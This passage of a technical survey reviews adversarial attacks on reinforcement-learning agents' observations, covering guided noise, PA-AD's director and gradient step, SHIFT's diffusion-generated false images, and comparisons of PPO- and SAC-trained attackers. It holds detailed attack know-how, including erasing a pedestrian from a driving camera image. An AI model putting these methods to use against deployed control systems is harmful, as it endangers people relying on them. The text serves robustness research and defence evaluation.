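An attacker that knows the victim's policy can do better than random noise. Russo and Proutiere let it mix in the direction that a gradient attack would choose. At each step, with probability $p$, the attacker replaces the random noise $e_t$ with

$$e'_t=(1-\omega_t)\,e_t+\omega_t\,h\big(-\nabla_sJ(\pi(\cdot|s_t),y_t)\big).$$

Here $y_t$ is the action the victim is least likely to take, and $J$ is a loss that falls as that action becomes more likely. The function $h$ normalises the gradient, either by dividing it by its length or by taking the sign of each component. The weight $\omega_t$ is the difference between the victim's highest and lowest action probabilities. If the victim learned Q-values, the attacker first converts them to probabilities with a softmax.

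The weight $\omega_t$ strengthens the guidance in states where the victim strongly prefers one action. With Q-values of −80, −76 and −70, the softmax gives the best action a probability of 99.7%, and $\omega_t$ is almost 1. With −70.2, −70.1 and −70, the probabilities are nearly equal, $\omega_t$ is 0.07, and the noise stays mostly random. These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards were ten times larger, $\omega_t$ in the second case would be 0.58, although the victim's decision would be no more important.

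When $\omega_t$ is close to 1 and $h$ divides by the length, the guided noise has a length of about 1, or 20 times the budget. Unless the actor's own output is also large, the projected perturbation is then close to the gradient attack's. The replay buffer therefore fills with examples of a reasonably good attack for the critic to learn from. Guidance at every step would limit the attacker, because the gradient attack relies on the value of actions to an undisturbed victim. The random choice with probability $p$ preserves some undirected exploration.

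Russo and Proutiere tested the idea on MountainCar with $p=0.35$ and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05. The table summarises 500 episodes per method, 100 from each of five random seeds. A return of −200 means the car ran out of time.

| Attack | Mean return | Standard deviation | Victim's best episode | Victim's worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −103.4 | 9.2 | −82 | −115 |
| Gradient attack | −134.6 | 33.1 | −81 | −200 |
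| Learned attack, uniform noise | −163.2 | 35.0 | −81 | −200 |
| Learned attack, guided noise | −173.6 | 30.0 | −85 | −200 |

The greatest possible loss is 96.6 points, from −103.4 to −200. The gradient attack causes 32 per cent of that maximum, the attacker trained with uniform noise 62 per cent, and the one trained with guided noise 73 per cent. Learning accounts for most of the improvement over the gradient attack, and guidance adds 10.4 points. Each attack failed in some episodes, where the car reached the top as quickly as in its best runs without interference.

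If the 500 episodes were independent, the standard error of that 10.4-point difference would be about 2 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain it. But episodes against the same trained attacker are weak evidence of how much the result would vary if the training were repeated, and Russo and Proutiere do not report the variation between seeds. They also caution that the improvement depends heavily on the choice of parameters. Guidance should matter least on MountainCar, since a third of random directions already achieve half the maximum harm. By the $1/\sqrt n$ calculation, guidance would help much more on Ant, provided the gradient attack points in a useful direction, but Russo and Proutiere tested it only on MountainCar.

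## Attacking in a smaller space

The methods so far improve how the attacker optimises an action as large as the observation. An attacker can also use a smaller action space. In Pong, it can choose where the ball should appear and have a drawing routine produce the pixels. If it knows the victim's network, it can choose which action the victim should take next and then compute an observation that makes the victim take it.

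### Four coordinates in Pong

Pong is a video version of table tennis. The victim receives images of 84 × 84 pixels, but it mostly needs the positions of the ball and the two bats. Russo and Proutiere located these objects with a filter that detects outlines. The ball has two coordinates and each bat has one, since it only moves up and down, so four numbers describe the image. At each step their attacker shifts one of these numbers by one pixel in either direction, which gives eight possible shifts, few enough for a DQN.

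The victim achieved the maximum score at the start of the attacker's training, but after 500 episodes its score was close to the lowest possible. The attacker's exploration rate started at 0.95, so nearly all its early shifts were random, and they did not visibly lower the victim's score. The damage therefore comes from choosing which object to move and when, not from the shifts themselves. The attacker trained for two million steps, half as many as the victim, and needed only states and rewards.

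The method requires a map from images to features and another from features back to images. Formally, Russo and Proutiere require a one-to-one correspondence between states and features, under which the ball of allowed false states becomes a set that is easy to describe. In Pong, the map back to images only has to erase a small rectangle from a plain background and redraw it one pixel away. Moving a pedestrian in a camera image is much harder, because the attacker has to fill in the street behind the pedestrian. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* objects that such features take expert knowledge and can be hard to obtain in real applications. Russo and Proutiere think a serious adversary would very likely do this work anyway.

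The restriction also excludes most perturbations that a norm ball allows. DQN can at best find the strongest attack that moves an object, so it can't exploit any sensitivity the victim's network has to faint patterns that don't correspond to movement of the ball or bats.

Russo and Proutiere put the size of their perturbation at $\varepsilon=0.013$ in the space of full images. They probably used the $\ell_2$ radius of Huang and colleagues, $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, which is about 1.1 here, the equivalent of changing four pixels by a little over half the brightness range. The figure can't be an $\ell_\infty$ distance, because a pixel that changes from background to ball changes by much more than 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Russo and Proutiere warn against a direct comparison with the gradient attacks of Huang and colleagues, which alter every pixel of four frames by tiny fractions. The Pong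 attacker alters a few pixels of one frame, in whole steps of an 8-bit image, so storing the result as an ordinary picture would preserve its perturbations.

### A director and a gradient step

The attack space can also be reduced without hand-made features, because the attacker's changes to the observation affect the environment only through the victim's response. Atari games have at most 18 joystick moves, so at most 18 probabilities describe that response, however many pixels the image has. Russo and Proutiere's white-box critic already used this, but their actor still had to output every component of the perturbation.

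*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduces PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which divides the attack into two parts. The *director*, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's behaviour should change. The *actor* then searches the norm ball for an observation that produces this change. Unlike the actor in an actor-critic method, this actor has no weights to train. It solves a small optimisation problem at each step using the gradients of the victim's network. To avoid confusion, we call it the *gradient step* from here on.

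One step of the attack runs as follows.

1. The director observes the true state $s$ and outputs a choice $\hat a$.
2. The gradient step computes a false state $\bar s$ within the budget that moves the victim towards $\hat a$.
3. The victim acts on $\bar s$ and earns $r$, and the environment moves to $s'$.
4. The director stores $(s,\hat a,-r,s')$ and updates its policy with any standard algorithm.

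The form of $\hat a$ depends on the victim. If the victim always takes the discrete action to which its network gives the highest score, $\hat a$ is simply one of those actions. Writing $\pi(a|x)$ for the score of action $a$ after observation $x$, the gradient step looks for

$$\bar s=\arg\max_{x\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a|x)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a|x)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the target action's score minus the highest score among the other actions, so the victim takes $\hat a$ whenever the term is positive. The scores vary smoothly with the observation even though the chosen action changes abruptly, so they provide a usable gradient for the gradient step. The director chooses among a few actions, the kind of problem DQN was designed for.

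If the victim draws its action at random from the probabilities $\pi(\cdot|s)$, the director chooses a direction $d$ in which to push them. The components of $d$ lie between −1 and 1 and add up to zero, because probabilities always sum to one. The gradient step should then move the probabilities as far as possible in exactly this direction:

$$\max_{\bar s\in B(s)}\|\Delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta^\top d=\|\Delta\|\,\|d\|,\qquad\Delta=\pi(\cdot|\bar s)-\pi(\cdot|s).$$

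For example, suppose the victim's probabilities are $(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$ and the director chooses $d=(-1,\,0,\,1)$. A false state that changes them to $(0.3,\,0.3,\,0.4)$ satisfies the constraint, since $\Delta=(-0.2,\,0,\,0.2)$ is parallel to $d$. An exactly parallel change is hard to find in practice, so the implementation maximises

$$\|\Delta\|+\lambda\cos(\Delta,d)$$

instead, with $\lambda=1$ in the main experiments. At the true state $\Delta$ is zero and the cosine is undefined, so the search has to start from a slightly different observation.

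For a victim with continuous actions, the director outputs a target action $\hat a$ and the gradient step minimises $\|\pi(\bar s)-\hat a\|$. If the victim samples from a Gaussian, $\pi(\bar s)$ can denote the Gaussian's mean. A more precise version also controls the spread by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's distribution and a narrow Gaussian around $\hat a$. On Ant, the director outputs eight numbers, while a direct attacker outputs 111.

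The published implementation solves all these problems with a single step of the fast gradient sign method, which always uses the whole budget. Suppose a victim's motor command is 0.2 and changes with three sensor readings at rates of 2, −1 and 0.5. If the director's target is −1 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the gradient step shifts the readings by $(-0.05,\,+0.05,\,-0.05)$, and the command falls by 0.175 to 0.025. If the target is 0.1, which is within reach, the step is the same and the command still falls to 0.025, whereas projected gradient descent could stop at 0.1.

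The director needs no information about such shortcomings. The gradient step is part of its environment, as the victim is, and the stored rewards reflect what the victim actually did. An inaccurate gradient step therefore reduces the range of attacks the director can carry out, but the director still learns from their true effects.

### When the smaller choice loses nothing

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that an optimal director and the gradient step together form an optimal attack on the observations. The proof assumes a fixed victim, an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and a gradient step that solves its optimization problem exactly.

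If a victim always takes its top-scoring action, perturbations that cause the same action have the same value to the attacker. When the best perturbation makes the victim turn left, the director can choose "left", and an exact search will find a perturbation that has this effect. The same reasoning extends to a deterministic victim with continuous actions, although the published proof covers only the finite case.

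A randomising victim is less simple, because the director chooses only the direction of the change in the probabilities and never how far to go. This is harmless because of a property of MDPs. If a policy changes along a straight line in one state and stays the same in all others, the value of every state moves in one direction only, or not at all. Consider a state with two actions, one that ends the episode at no cost and another that costs one point and leads back to the same state. If the victim picks the second with probability $p$, its value satisfies $V=p(-1+\gamma V)$, so

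$$V=-\frac{p}{1-\gamma p}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the value is −0.11 for $p=0.1$, −0.99 for $p=0.5$ and −8.3 for $p=0.9$. It never turns back up on the way.

Now suppose that an optimal attack moves the probabilities in some state only part of the way that the budget allows. Because the attack is optimal, leaving that state alone can't be worse for the victim. The victim's value therefore falls or stays level as the change grows from zero to the partial change, and it must continue to do so up to the furthest point. Going all the way is at least as harmful, so some optimal attack always goes as far as it can in whatever direction it takes.

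No such rule holds for the observation itself. In the earlier example, the victim errs only when a reading shifts by between 0.02 and 0.03, so a larger shift does less harm. An exact search would find this range once the director specified the disastrous action. A single gradient-sign step with a budget of 0.05 would overshoot it, and the theorem does not cover that implementation.

The theorem also gives PA-AD no theoretical advantage over a direct attacker. In the method of Zhang and colleagues (2021), which the PA-AD paper calls SA-RL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning outputs the whole perturbation, and its optimal solution is also an optimal attack. Neither method is guaranteed to find that solution with a neural network and limited data. The case for PA-AD therefore depends on experiments showing that its smaller problem is easier to learn, and that this outweighs the losses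 from an approximate gradient step.

### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

The Atari experiments attack victims trained with either DQN or A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method. Each budget limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. The PA-AD and SA-RL attackers were trained for the same number of steps with ACKTR, also an on-policy actor-critic method. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes for seven of the 13 pairs of victim and game, with standard deviations across episodes. The column for gradient attacks gives the score under whichever tested gradient attack did the most damage.

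| Victim and game | Budget $\varepsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Best gradient attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 ± 18 | 94 ± 6 | 19 ± 11 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 ± 2 | 20 ± 1 | −21 ± 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | 9 ± 1 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 ± 12,331 | 43,615 ± 7,183 | 0 ± 0 |
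| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 ± 862 | 8,152 ± 3,113 | 2,304 ± 838 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −11 ± 7 | 20 ± 1 | −13 ± 6 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 74 ± 95 | 353 ± 79 | 44 ± 62 |

PA-AD left the victim with the lowest average score in all 13 cases, though its lead over the best gradient attack was negligible on Seaquest with DQN and small on Pong with A2C. SA-RL did about as much harm as random noise, which means it failed to learn, since an optimal direct attacker would do at least as much harm as any other attack. This failure is consistent with the calculation that the noise in a stochastic policy gradient grows with the number of action components, which runs into the thousands here. The experiment doesn't show how a deterministic actor with a replay buffer would have done on the same images.

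Rounding the image to 8 bits would erase a perturbation of 0.0002, just as it erases the perturbations of Huang and colleagues. To use such a perturbation, an attacker has to alter the image after it is converted to real numbers and before it reaches the victim's network. An attacker could in principle introduce Russo and Proutiere's shifted bat through the camera or the screen instead.

The simulated robots are a fairer test of SA-RL because their observations are small enough for it to learn an attack. The victims and both learned attackers were trained with PPO, and each average covers 50 episodes. Robust SARSA is a gradient attack that descends a Q-function learned for the attack.

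| Task | Numbers chosen by SA-RL | Numbers chosen by the director | Budget $\varepsilon$ | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 ± 238 | 636 ± 9 | 160 ± 136 |
| Walker | 17 | 6 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 ± 654 | 1,086 ± 516 | 804 ± 130 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 ± 758 | −660 ± 218 | −356 ± 307 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 ± 227 | −872 ± 436 | −2,580 ± 872 |

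PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL on three of the four tasks, and its lead was largest on Ant, where it shrinks the attacker's action space the most. SA-RL did better on HalfCheetah, even though it has no access to the victim's network. A direct attacker can evidently learn well when the perturbation has 17 components, and it isn't limited to perturbations that a single gradient-sign step can produce. The standard deviations again measure variation between episodes, not between training runs.

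The difference was much greater against victims that had been hardened by training. Ant victims trained with two earlier defences had returns of 2,511 and 3,765 under SA-RL but −1,296 and 220 under PA-AD, so testing with SA-RL alone would have overstated their robustness. PA-AD was the strongest attack against 11 of 12 hardened victims. The exception was a Hopper victim trained against PA-AD itself, which had a return of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL. A generally stronger attack can therefore fail to exploit a weakness that another attack exploits.

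All of this requires white-box access, because the gradient step differentiates the victim's network. An attacker without access would need a substitute model for the gradients. The attack would then lose its optimality guarantee, though the director could still learn from the real victim's rewards which transferred perturbations work. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* does not test this variant and argues that its method is more useful to defenders, who have the victim's network and want to know the worst case.

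### Observations from a generative model

A few lines of code can redraw a bat in Pong, and a model that generates images could make similar changes to scenes that nobody can redraw by hand. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model in an attack called SHIFT, which replaces the observation with a newly generated image. The attacker still outputs every pixel, but the model keeps the new image close to those the environment could produce, so the space contains fewer candidates.

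SHIFT uses a *diffusion model*, a neural network trained to remove noise from images. The model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has produced a new image that resembles its training data. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary play to generate the next observation given the last four observations and actions. During an attack, three influences act on each denoising step.

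The first is the history, which makes the image a plausible continuation of what came before. The second is the victim's Q-function. If the model proposes $\mu_i$ as the mean of the next, cleaner image and $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise variance at that stage, SHIFT moves the mean to

$$\mu_i-\sigma_i^2\,\nabla_{\bar s}\log Q^\pi\big(s,\pi(\bar s)\big),$$

which favours images that make the victim take a bad action in the true state. The third is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal observations. It reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so SHIFT adjusts the image to lower the reconstruction error.

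SHIFT trains no attacker policy, and because the formula contains $Q^\pi$, it is short-sighted in the same way as the critic attack of Pattanaik and colleagues. A learned director could plan ahead by choosing the action that the generated image should provoke, but training it would require running the diffusion model at every step.

Norm limits are a poor way to judge an attack of this kind. In a driving simulator, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 15/255 covers the image in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they are. Erasing one pedestrian changes a few pixels by far more than 15/255, yet the result looks like an ordinary empty crossing. Sun and colleagues replace the norm limit with several requirements. A false observation is *realistic* if it lies close to some state that the environment can reach, and it changes the *meaning* of the scene if that nearby state differs from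 the true one. It is *aligned with the history* if the nearby state could have followed what the victim saw before. A sequence of observations is *faithful* if it stays close to the true sequence. None of these is easy to compute, so the experiments use substitutes, such as the autoencoder's reconstruction error for realism and a standard image similarity index for faithfulness.

Two versions of SHIFT make different compromises. SHIFT-O continues from the true history and changes a detail. If it removes a pedestrian, for instance, the pedestrian vanishes abruptly. SHIFT-I continues from the false observations the victim has already seen, so it can show a car that has crossed the junction while the real car is still approaching. Its observations are consistent over time but soon differ greatly from the truth. Sun and colleagues argue that existing attacks achieve at most two of three aims: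 changing the meaning of an observation, fitting the history and staying faithful to the true state.

The table compares attacks on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, where an undefended victim scores 34.1 when it isn't attacked. The victim in the table has a defence called DP-DQN, which uses its own diffusion model to clean each observation before the victim acts. A similarity of 1 means the false image is identical to the true one.

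| Attack | Victim's return | Actions changed | Reconstruction error | Similarity to the true image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 15/255 | 29.0 ± 1.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 0.746 |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 30.8 ± 1.0 | 6.5% | 3.47 | 0.996 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 ± 1.1 | 10.3% | 6.06 | 0.589 |
| Rotating the image by one degree | 27.2 ± 0.7 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.824 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 ± 3.2 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.999 |
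| SHIFT-I | 10.6 ± 2.5 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.990 |

The defence removes most of PA-AD's effect, even at budgets many times the 0.0003 at which PA-AD reduced an undefended Freeway victim's score to 9. It can't restore a car that the attacker erased, because the image already looks normal without it. SHIFT-O changed fewer of the victim's actions than rotating the image did but lowered its score more, presumably because the Q-function identifies the actions that matter. The low reconstruction errors are weaker evidence of stealth, since SHIFT reduces this error while generating the image.

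Sun and colleagues also limited the attack to the quarter of time steps where the victim's best and worst actions differ most in value. In the shooting game Doom, an undefended victim scores 75.4 when it isn't attacked. At this frequency, SHIFT-O reduced the score only to 55, while SHIFT-I reduced it to −326. But SHIFT-I doesn't show the victim real observations on the remaining steps. It keeps generating its imaginary sequence, without using the Q-function to steer it. On Freeway, steering on a quarter of the steps did more damage than steering on all of them: the undefended victim averaged 6.2 in the first case and 12.2 in the second. Much of the harm from SHIFT-I may therefore come from cutting the victim off from the real game, and less from how each image is chosen.

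## How strong the trained attackers are

Russo and Proutiere trained one DDPG attacker for each of four control tasks, against a single victim and with a budget of $\varepsilon=0.05$. They then tested each attacker on that victim and two others that had learned with the same algorithm. The victims on MountainCar and CartPole choose among discrete actions and learned with DQN, while those on continuous MountainCar and LunarLander learned with DDPG. Each attacker played 300 episodes per victim, 30 from each of ten random seeds. For comparison, Russo and Proutiere also ran Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient attack, the strongest gradient attack they had tried.

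### Four small control tasks

The table gives the average loss as a percentage of the discounted return that the victim earns without interference. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Task | Components of the perturbation | Gradient attack, original victim | Trained attacker, original victim | Trained attacker, three victims | Trained attacker, other two victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
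| MountainCar | 2 | 14.5% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 17.8% |
| CartPole | 4 | 6.3% | 16.5% | 16.8% | 16.9% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 2 | 1.0% | 10.4% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| LunarLander | 8 | none | 17.9% | 11.8% | 8.8% |

The trained attacker did more damage than the gradient attack on every task. The gradient attack hardly worked on the two continuous tasks, and the LunarLander victim scored 0.4 per cent better with it than without it. However, Russo and Proutiere used a weaker version of the gradient attack than the original. The original tries perturbations of several random sizes along the gradient, whereas they always used the largest size allowed, to save computing time. A full-size step can overshoot, and an attacker that also tries smaller steps can discard any that help the victim.

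The ten seeds vary the starting conditions of the episodes, but each task had only one trained attacker, so the results don't show how much the damage would vary between training runs. The main argument for using a deterministic actor is that it works in large perturbation spaces, but the perturbations here have only two to eight components, too few to test this.

The attacks generalised well to other victims on CartPole and continuous MountainCar. On LunarLander, however, the other two victims lost only about half as much as the original one, and on MountainCar they lost about a third as much, hardly more than under the gradient attack. Russo and Proutiere saw no real difference between the losses of the original victims and the averages over all three, and took this as a sign that the attacks generalise well. The comparison with the gradient attack relies on a figure of 28.5 per cent from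 a chart in which the victims are not identified, but this fits the 30 per cent average loss they report at a slightly larger budget of 0.07. The MountainCar attacker seems to have learned the weaknesses of one particular network as well as those of the task.

### What a smooth policy guarantees

Victims with continuous actions lost less than those with discrete ones, at least on MountainCar. Russo and Proutiere suggest that smoothness is the reason, and prove a bound on the damage that any attack can do. Let $\alpha$ be the largest change in the victim's action probabilities that an allowed false state can cause, measured by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. Let $R$ be the largest possible magnitude of the reward, $\|V^\pi\|$ the largest magnitude of any state's value, and $D$ the largest change that the attack makes to any state's value.

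Three effects contribute to $D$. The victim takes different actions now, which changes its expected immediate reward by at most $2\alpha R$. Those actions lead to different states, which changes the expected future return by at most $2\alpha\gamma\|V^\pi\|$. The attack then continues from the next state, where it can change the value by at most $D$ again, discounted by $\gamma$. Together these give

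$$D\le 2\alpha\big(R+\gamma\|V^\pi\|\big)+\gamma D,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
D\le\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\big(R+\gamma\|V^\pi\|\big).$$

If the action probabilities change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between observations, then $\alpha\le L\varepsilon$, so the guaranteed limit on the damage shrinks in proportion to the budget $\varepsilon$.

The bound is very loose, though. At $\gamma=0.99$, the rewards allow a value of at most $100R$. For a victim with that value, the bound becomes $D\le200\,\alpha\,\|V^\pi\|$, which rules out a total loss only if no perturbation can change the action probabilities by more than half a percentage point.

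The bound also cannot explain the results for the DDPG victims, which are deterministic and so put all their probability on one action. If a false reading moves a motor command from 0.50 to 0.51, the old and new distributions have no action in common, and their total variation distance is 1. The distance is also 1 when a DQN victim switches from full left to full right, so the bound treats the two changes as equally dangerous.

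Measuring the distance between the actions themselves gives a more useful limit. The total damage equals the sum, over the steps of the attacked episode, of the discounted differences $V^\pi(s_t)-Q^\pi(s_t,\pi(\bar s_t))$, each of which is the cost of one wrong action if the victim were left alone afterwards. Suppose the command changes by at most $L$ per unit of perturbation, and the Q-value by at most $K$ per unit of command. Each difference is then at most $KL\varepsilon$, and the total is at most

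$$\frac{KL\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A smooth controller on a forgiving task is therefore hard to damage with a small budget, because slightly wrong commands cost little.

A victim with discrete actions can have a similar guarantee if its Q-values are exact. It takes action $a'$ in the false state only if $a'$ is at least as good there as the action it would otherwise have chosen. If no Q-value changes by more than $K'$ per unit of distance between states, $a'$ can be at most $2K'\varepsilon$ worse than the best action in the true state. An abrupt switch between actions is therefore dangerous only when the victim's network estimates the values wrongly or the values change steeply from state to state, and an attacker can search for states where either happens.

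The percentages may also overstate the difference, because the two MountainCar tasks have different rewards. The discrete version deducts a point per frame, so every delay lowers the score directly. The continuous version awards 100 points at the top, minus a small penalty for using the engine, and a delay mostly just discounts that reward. One can convert the losses into delays by assuming that the car always reaches the top eventually. The discrete victim normally needs about 26 decisions, each covering four frames. A loss of 49.9 per cent then corresponds to about 16 extra decisions, and the three-victim average of 28.5 per cent to about nine. In the continuous version, a loss of 10 or 11 per cent corresponds to somewhere between 7 and 11 extra decisions, depending on how hard the engine works. By this rough measure, only the discrete victim that the attacker trained against was delayed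 clearly more than the continuous ones.

### PPO-trained attackers on simulated robots

Continuous actions give little protection on larger tasks with larger budgets. Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train SA-RL attackers, which output the whole perturbation, against victims that control simulated robots. On Ant, each of the 111 readings could shift by up to 0.15 on a normalised scale, so the perturbation could have a length of up to 1.58.

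The table compares SA-RL with other attacks on undefended victims. It gives the percentage of the normal return that each attack removed, averaged over 50 episodes. A loss above 100 per cent means the return became negative. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues show, SA-RL made the robot move away from its goal, whereas the best earlier attack only made it stop.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
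|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 34% | 33% | 23% | 7% |
| Critic attack, after Pattanaik and colleagues | 54% | 23% | 19% | 13% |
| Largest change in the action | 55% | 36% | 74% | 69% |
| The same, computed on an imitation of the victim | 29% | 38% | 77% | 36% |
| Robust SARSA | 75% | 70% | 93% | 95% |
| SA-RL | 80% | 76% | 109% | 115% |

The critic attack did less damage than random noise on two of the four robots. This is another reason for caution about the 2019 comparison, which used only an attack of this kind as a baseline. Robust SARSA, which uses its own Q-function, is much stronger. SA-RL beat it by only about five percentage points on Hopper and Walker2d, but by 16 on HalfCheetah and 20 on Ant. Learning to plan ahead therefore increased the damage on all four tasks, but an attack with a good Q-function already did most of it.

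SA-RL achieved this with less access to the victim, since it needs only states and rewards. The attack in the fourth row also works without the victim's network. It trains an imitation on 100 episodes of the victim's observations and actions, then computes perturbations on the imitation. On HalfCheetah this was as effective as computing them on the victim, but on Ant it reduced the return by only about half as much.

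Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers against each victim, varying the learning rates, the entropy bonus and other PPO settings, and reported the attacker that left the victim with the lowest return. For Robust SARSA, they chose the strongest of 30 trained Q-functions. These results show what a tester can find with an extensive search, and a single training run with default settings might do far less damage.

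They also tested victims hardened in various ways, including some with recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier observations. SA-RL was the strongest attack on 23 of all 28 victims, and Robust SARSA was the strongest on the other five, four of which were recurrent. The attacker also used a recurrent network against recurrent victims, because the effect of a false observation on them depends on earlier observations. The largest gap in favour of Robust SARSA was on a hardened, non-recurrent HalfCheetah victim, whose return was 2,709 under SA-RL and 2,170 under Robust SARSA. The SA-RL search, which covered more than a hundred attackers, therefore fell at least 539 points short of an optimal attack on this victim.

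### SAC-trained attackers against PPO-trained ones

An off-policy attacker should learn faster than PPO when the perturbation has many components, since it can reuse old data and follow a critic's gradient. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, to measure how well their defence works. They attacked ten kinds of victim on each of four robots. Half of the 40 victims had learned with PPO and half with SAC. On each robot, one PPO victim and one SAC victim were undefended, and the other eight were hardened. Every victim faced two attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, each trained once with SAC and once with PPO. PA-AD learns only the direction of the attack and uses a gradient step to compute the perturbation.

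The next table gives the undefended victims' average returns over 20 episodes, with standard deviations between episodes. The column for gradient attacks shows whichever one did the most damage, counting Robust SARSA as a gradient attack.

| Victim | No attack | Best gradient attack | SA-RL, SAC | SA-RL, PPO | PA-AD, SAC | PA-AD, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,018 ± 879 | 1,360 ± 227 | 2,828 ± 1,047 | 871 ± 146 | 2,683 ± 1,050 | 1,460 ± 510 |
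| Hopper, SAC | 3,199 ± 1 | 3,194 ± 391 | 2,979 ± 1 | 3,034 ± 1 | 3,166 ± 11 | 3,070 ± 2 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,895 ± 802 | 2,140 ± 1,256 | 540 ± 1,203 | 1,961 ± 1,087 | 624 ± 1,265 | 2,098 ± 1,057 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 5,866 ± 47 | 2,732 ± 2,710 | 2,143 ± 2,452 | 1,911 ± 2,525 | 337 ± 567 | 3,252 ± 2,773 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 5,917 ± 136 | 3,447 ± 143 | −128 ± 31 | −61 ± 86 | −65 ± 58 | −21 ± 77 |
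| HalfCheetah, SAC | 10,985 ± 117 | 3,288 ± 154 | −51 ± 267 | 936 ± 465 | 1,757 ± 409 | 1,171 ± 214 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,628 ± 440 | 1,975 ± 1,788 | 588 ± 735 | 511 ± 30 | −404 ± 139 | 143 ± 79 |
| Ant, SAC | 6,583 ± 1,852 | −106 ± 370 | −1,953 ± 1,213 | −725 ± 322 | −1,047 ± 700 | −7 ± 102 |

In every row, at least one trained attacker did more damage than the best gradient attack, but no single attacker was reliable. The SAC-trained SA-RL attacker, for example, reversed the SAC victim's progress on Ant but barely slowed the PPO victim on Hopper.

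Counting over all 40 victims shows how often each training algorithm produced the stronger attacker.

| Task | Components chosen by SA-RL | SA-RL stronger with SAC | SA-RL stronger with PPO | PA-AD stronger with SAC | PA-AD stronger with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Ant | 111 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
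| All four | | 17 | 23 | 24 | 16 |

Many of the wins are narrow. In ten of the 40 SA-RL comparisons, the gap between the two averages is less than twice its standard error. PPO won 18 of the other 30, and SAC won 12. Some statistically clear gaps are too small to matter. Against the five SAC victims on Hopper, the two SA-RL attackers were never more than 55 points apart, with returns of about 3,000.

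On Ant, where the perturbation is largest, SA-RL worked better with PPO than with SAC against eight of the ten victims, contrary to the argument for off-policy learning. Against three hardened PPO victims, the SAC-trained attacker reduced the return by only 3 to 10 per cent, while the PPO-trained attacker reduced it by 42 to 50 per cent. The largest gap was 2,972 points, for a hardened SAC victim that scored 4,710 against the SAC-trained attacker and 1,738 against the PPO-trained one.

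PA-AD helps test whether the number of action components explains SAC's weak results on Ant, because its director chooses only eight numbers there. With this smaller action, SAC produced the stronger attacker for half of the victims, compared with a fifth under SA-RL. SAC-trained PA-AD attackers on Ant also did more damage than SAC-trained SA-RL attackers for seven of the ten victims. SAC therefore seems to have had trouble with SA-RL's 111 components. However, it also did badly on Hopper, where SA-RL has only 11, so the number of components cannot be the whole explanation.

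With PPO, PA-AD's smaller action gave it no overall advantage. PA-AD did less damage than SA-RL to 28 of the 40 victims, including three of the four undefended PPO victims. By contrast, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* found PA-AD stronger than SA-RL on three of the same four robots. PA-AD's advantage evidently depends on the victim and on how thoroughly the tester searches for a good attacker.

### Seventy attempts against four

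The comparison between PPO and SAC was uneven. Nakanishi and colleagues made about 70 training runs with different seeds and settings to find the strongest PPO attacker for each victim. For the SAC attackers, they made four runs that differed only in their seeds. They reused most of the settings from the SAC victims, including two hidden layers of 256 units, a replay buffer of a million steps and 0.5 to 3 million training steps, depending on the robot. They did not adjust these settings for the attack, except to reverse the reward and change the target entropy for SA-RL.

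The PPO runs may have taken far more computation than the SAC runs. Four SAC runs on Ant total 12 million steps. Nakanishi and colleagues do not give the length of the PPO runs, but they trained a PPO attacker alongside a victim on Ant for about 10 million steps. At that length, 70 PPO runs would total 700 million steps.

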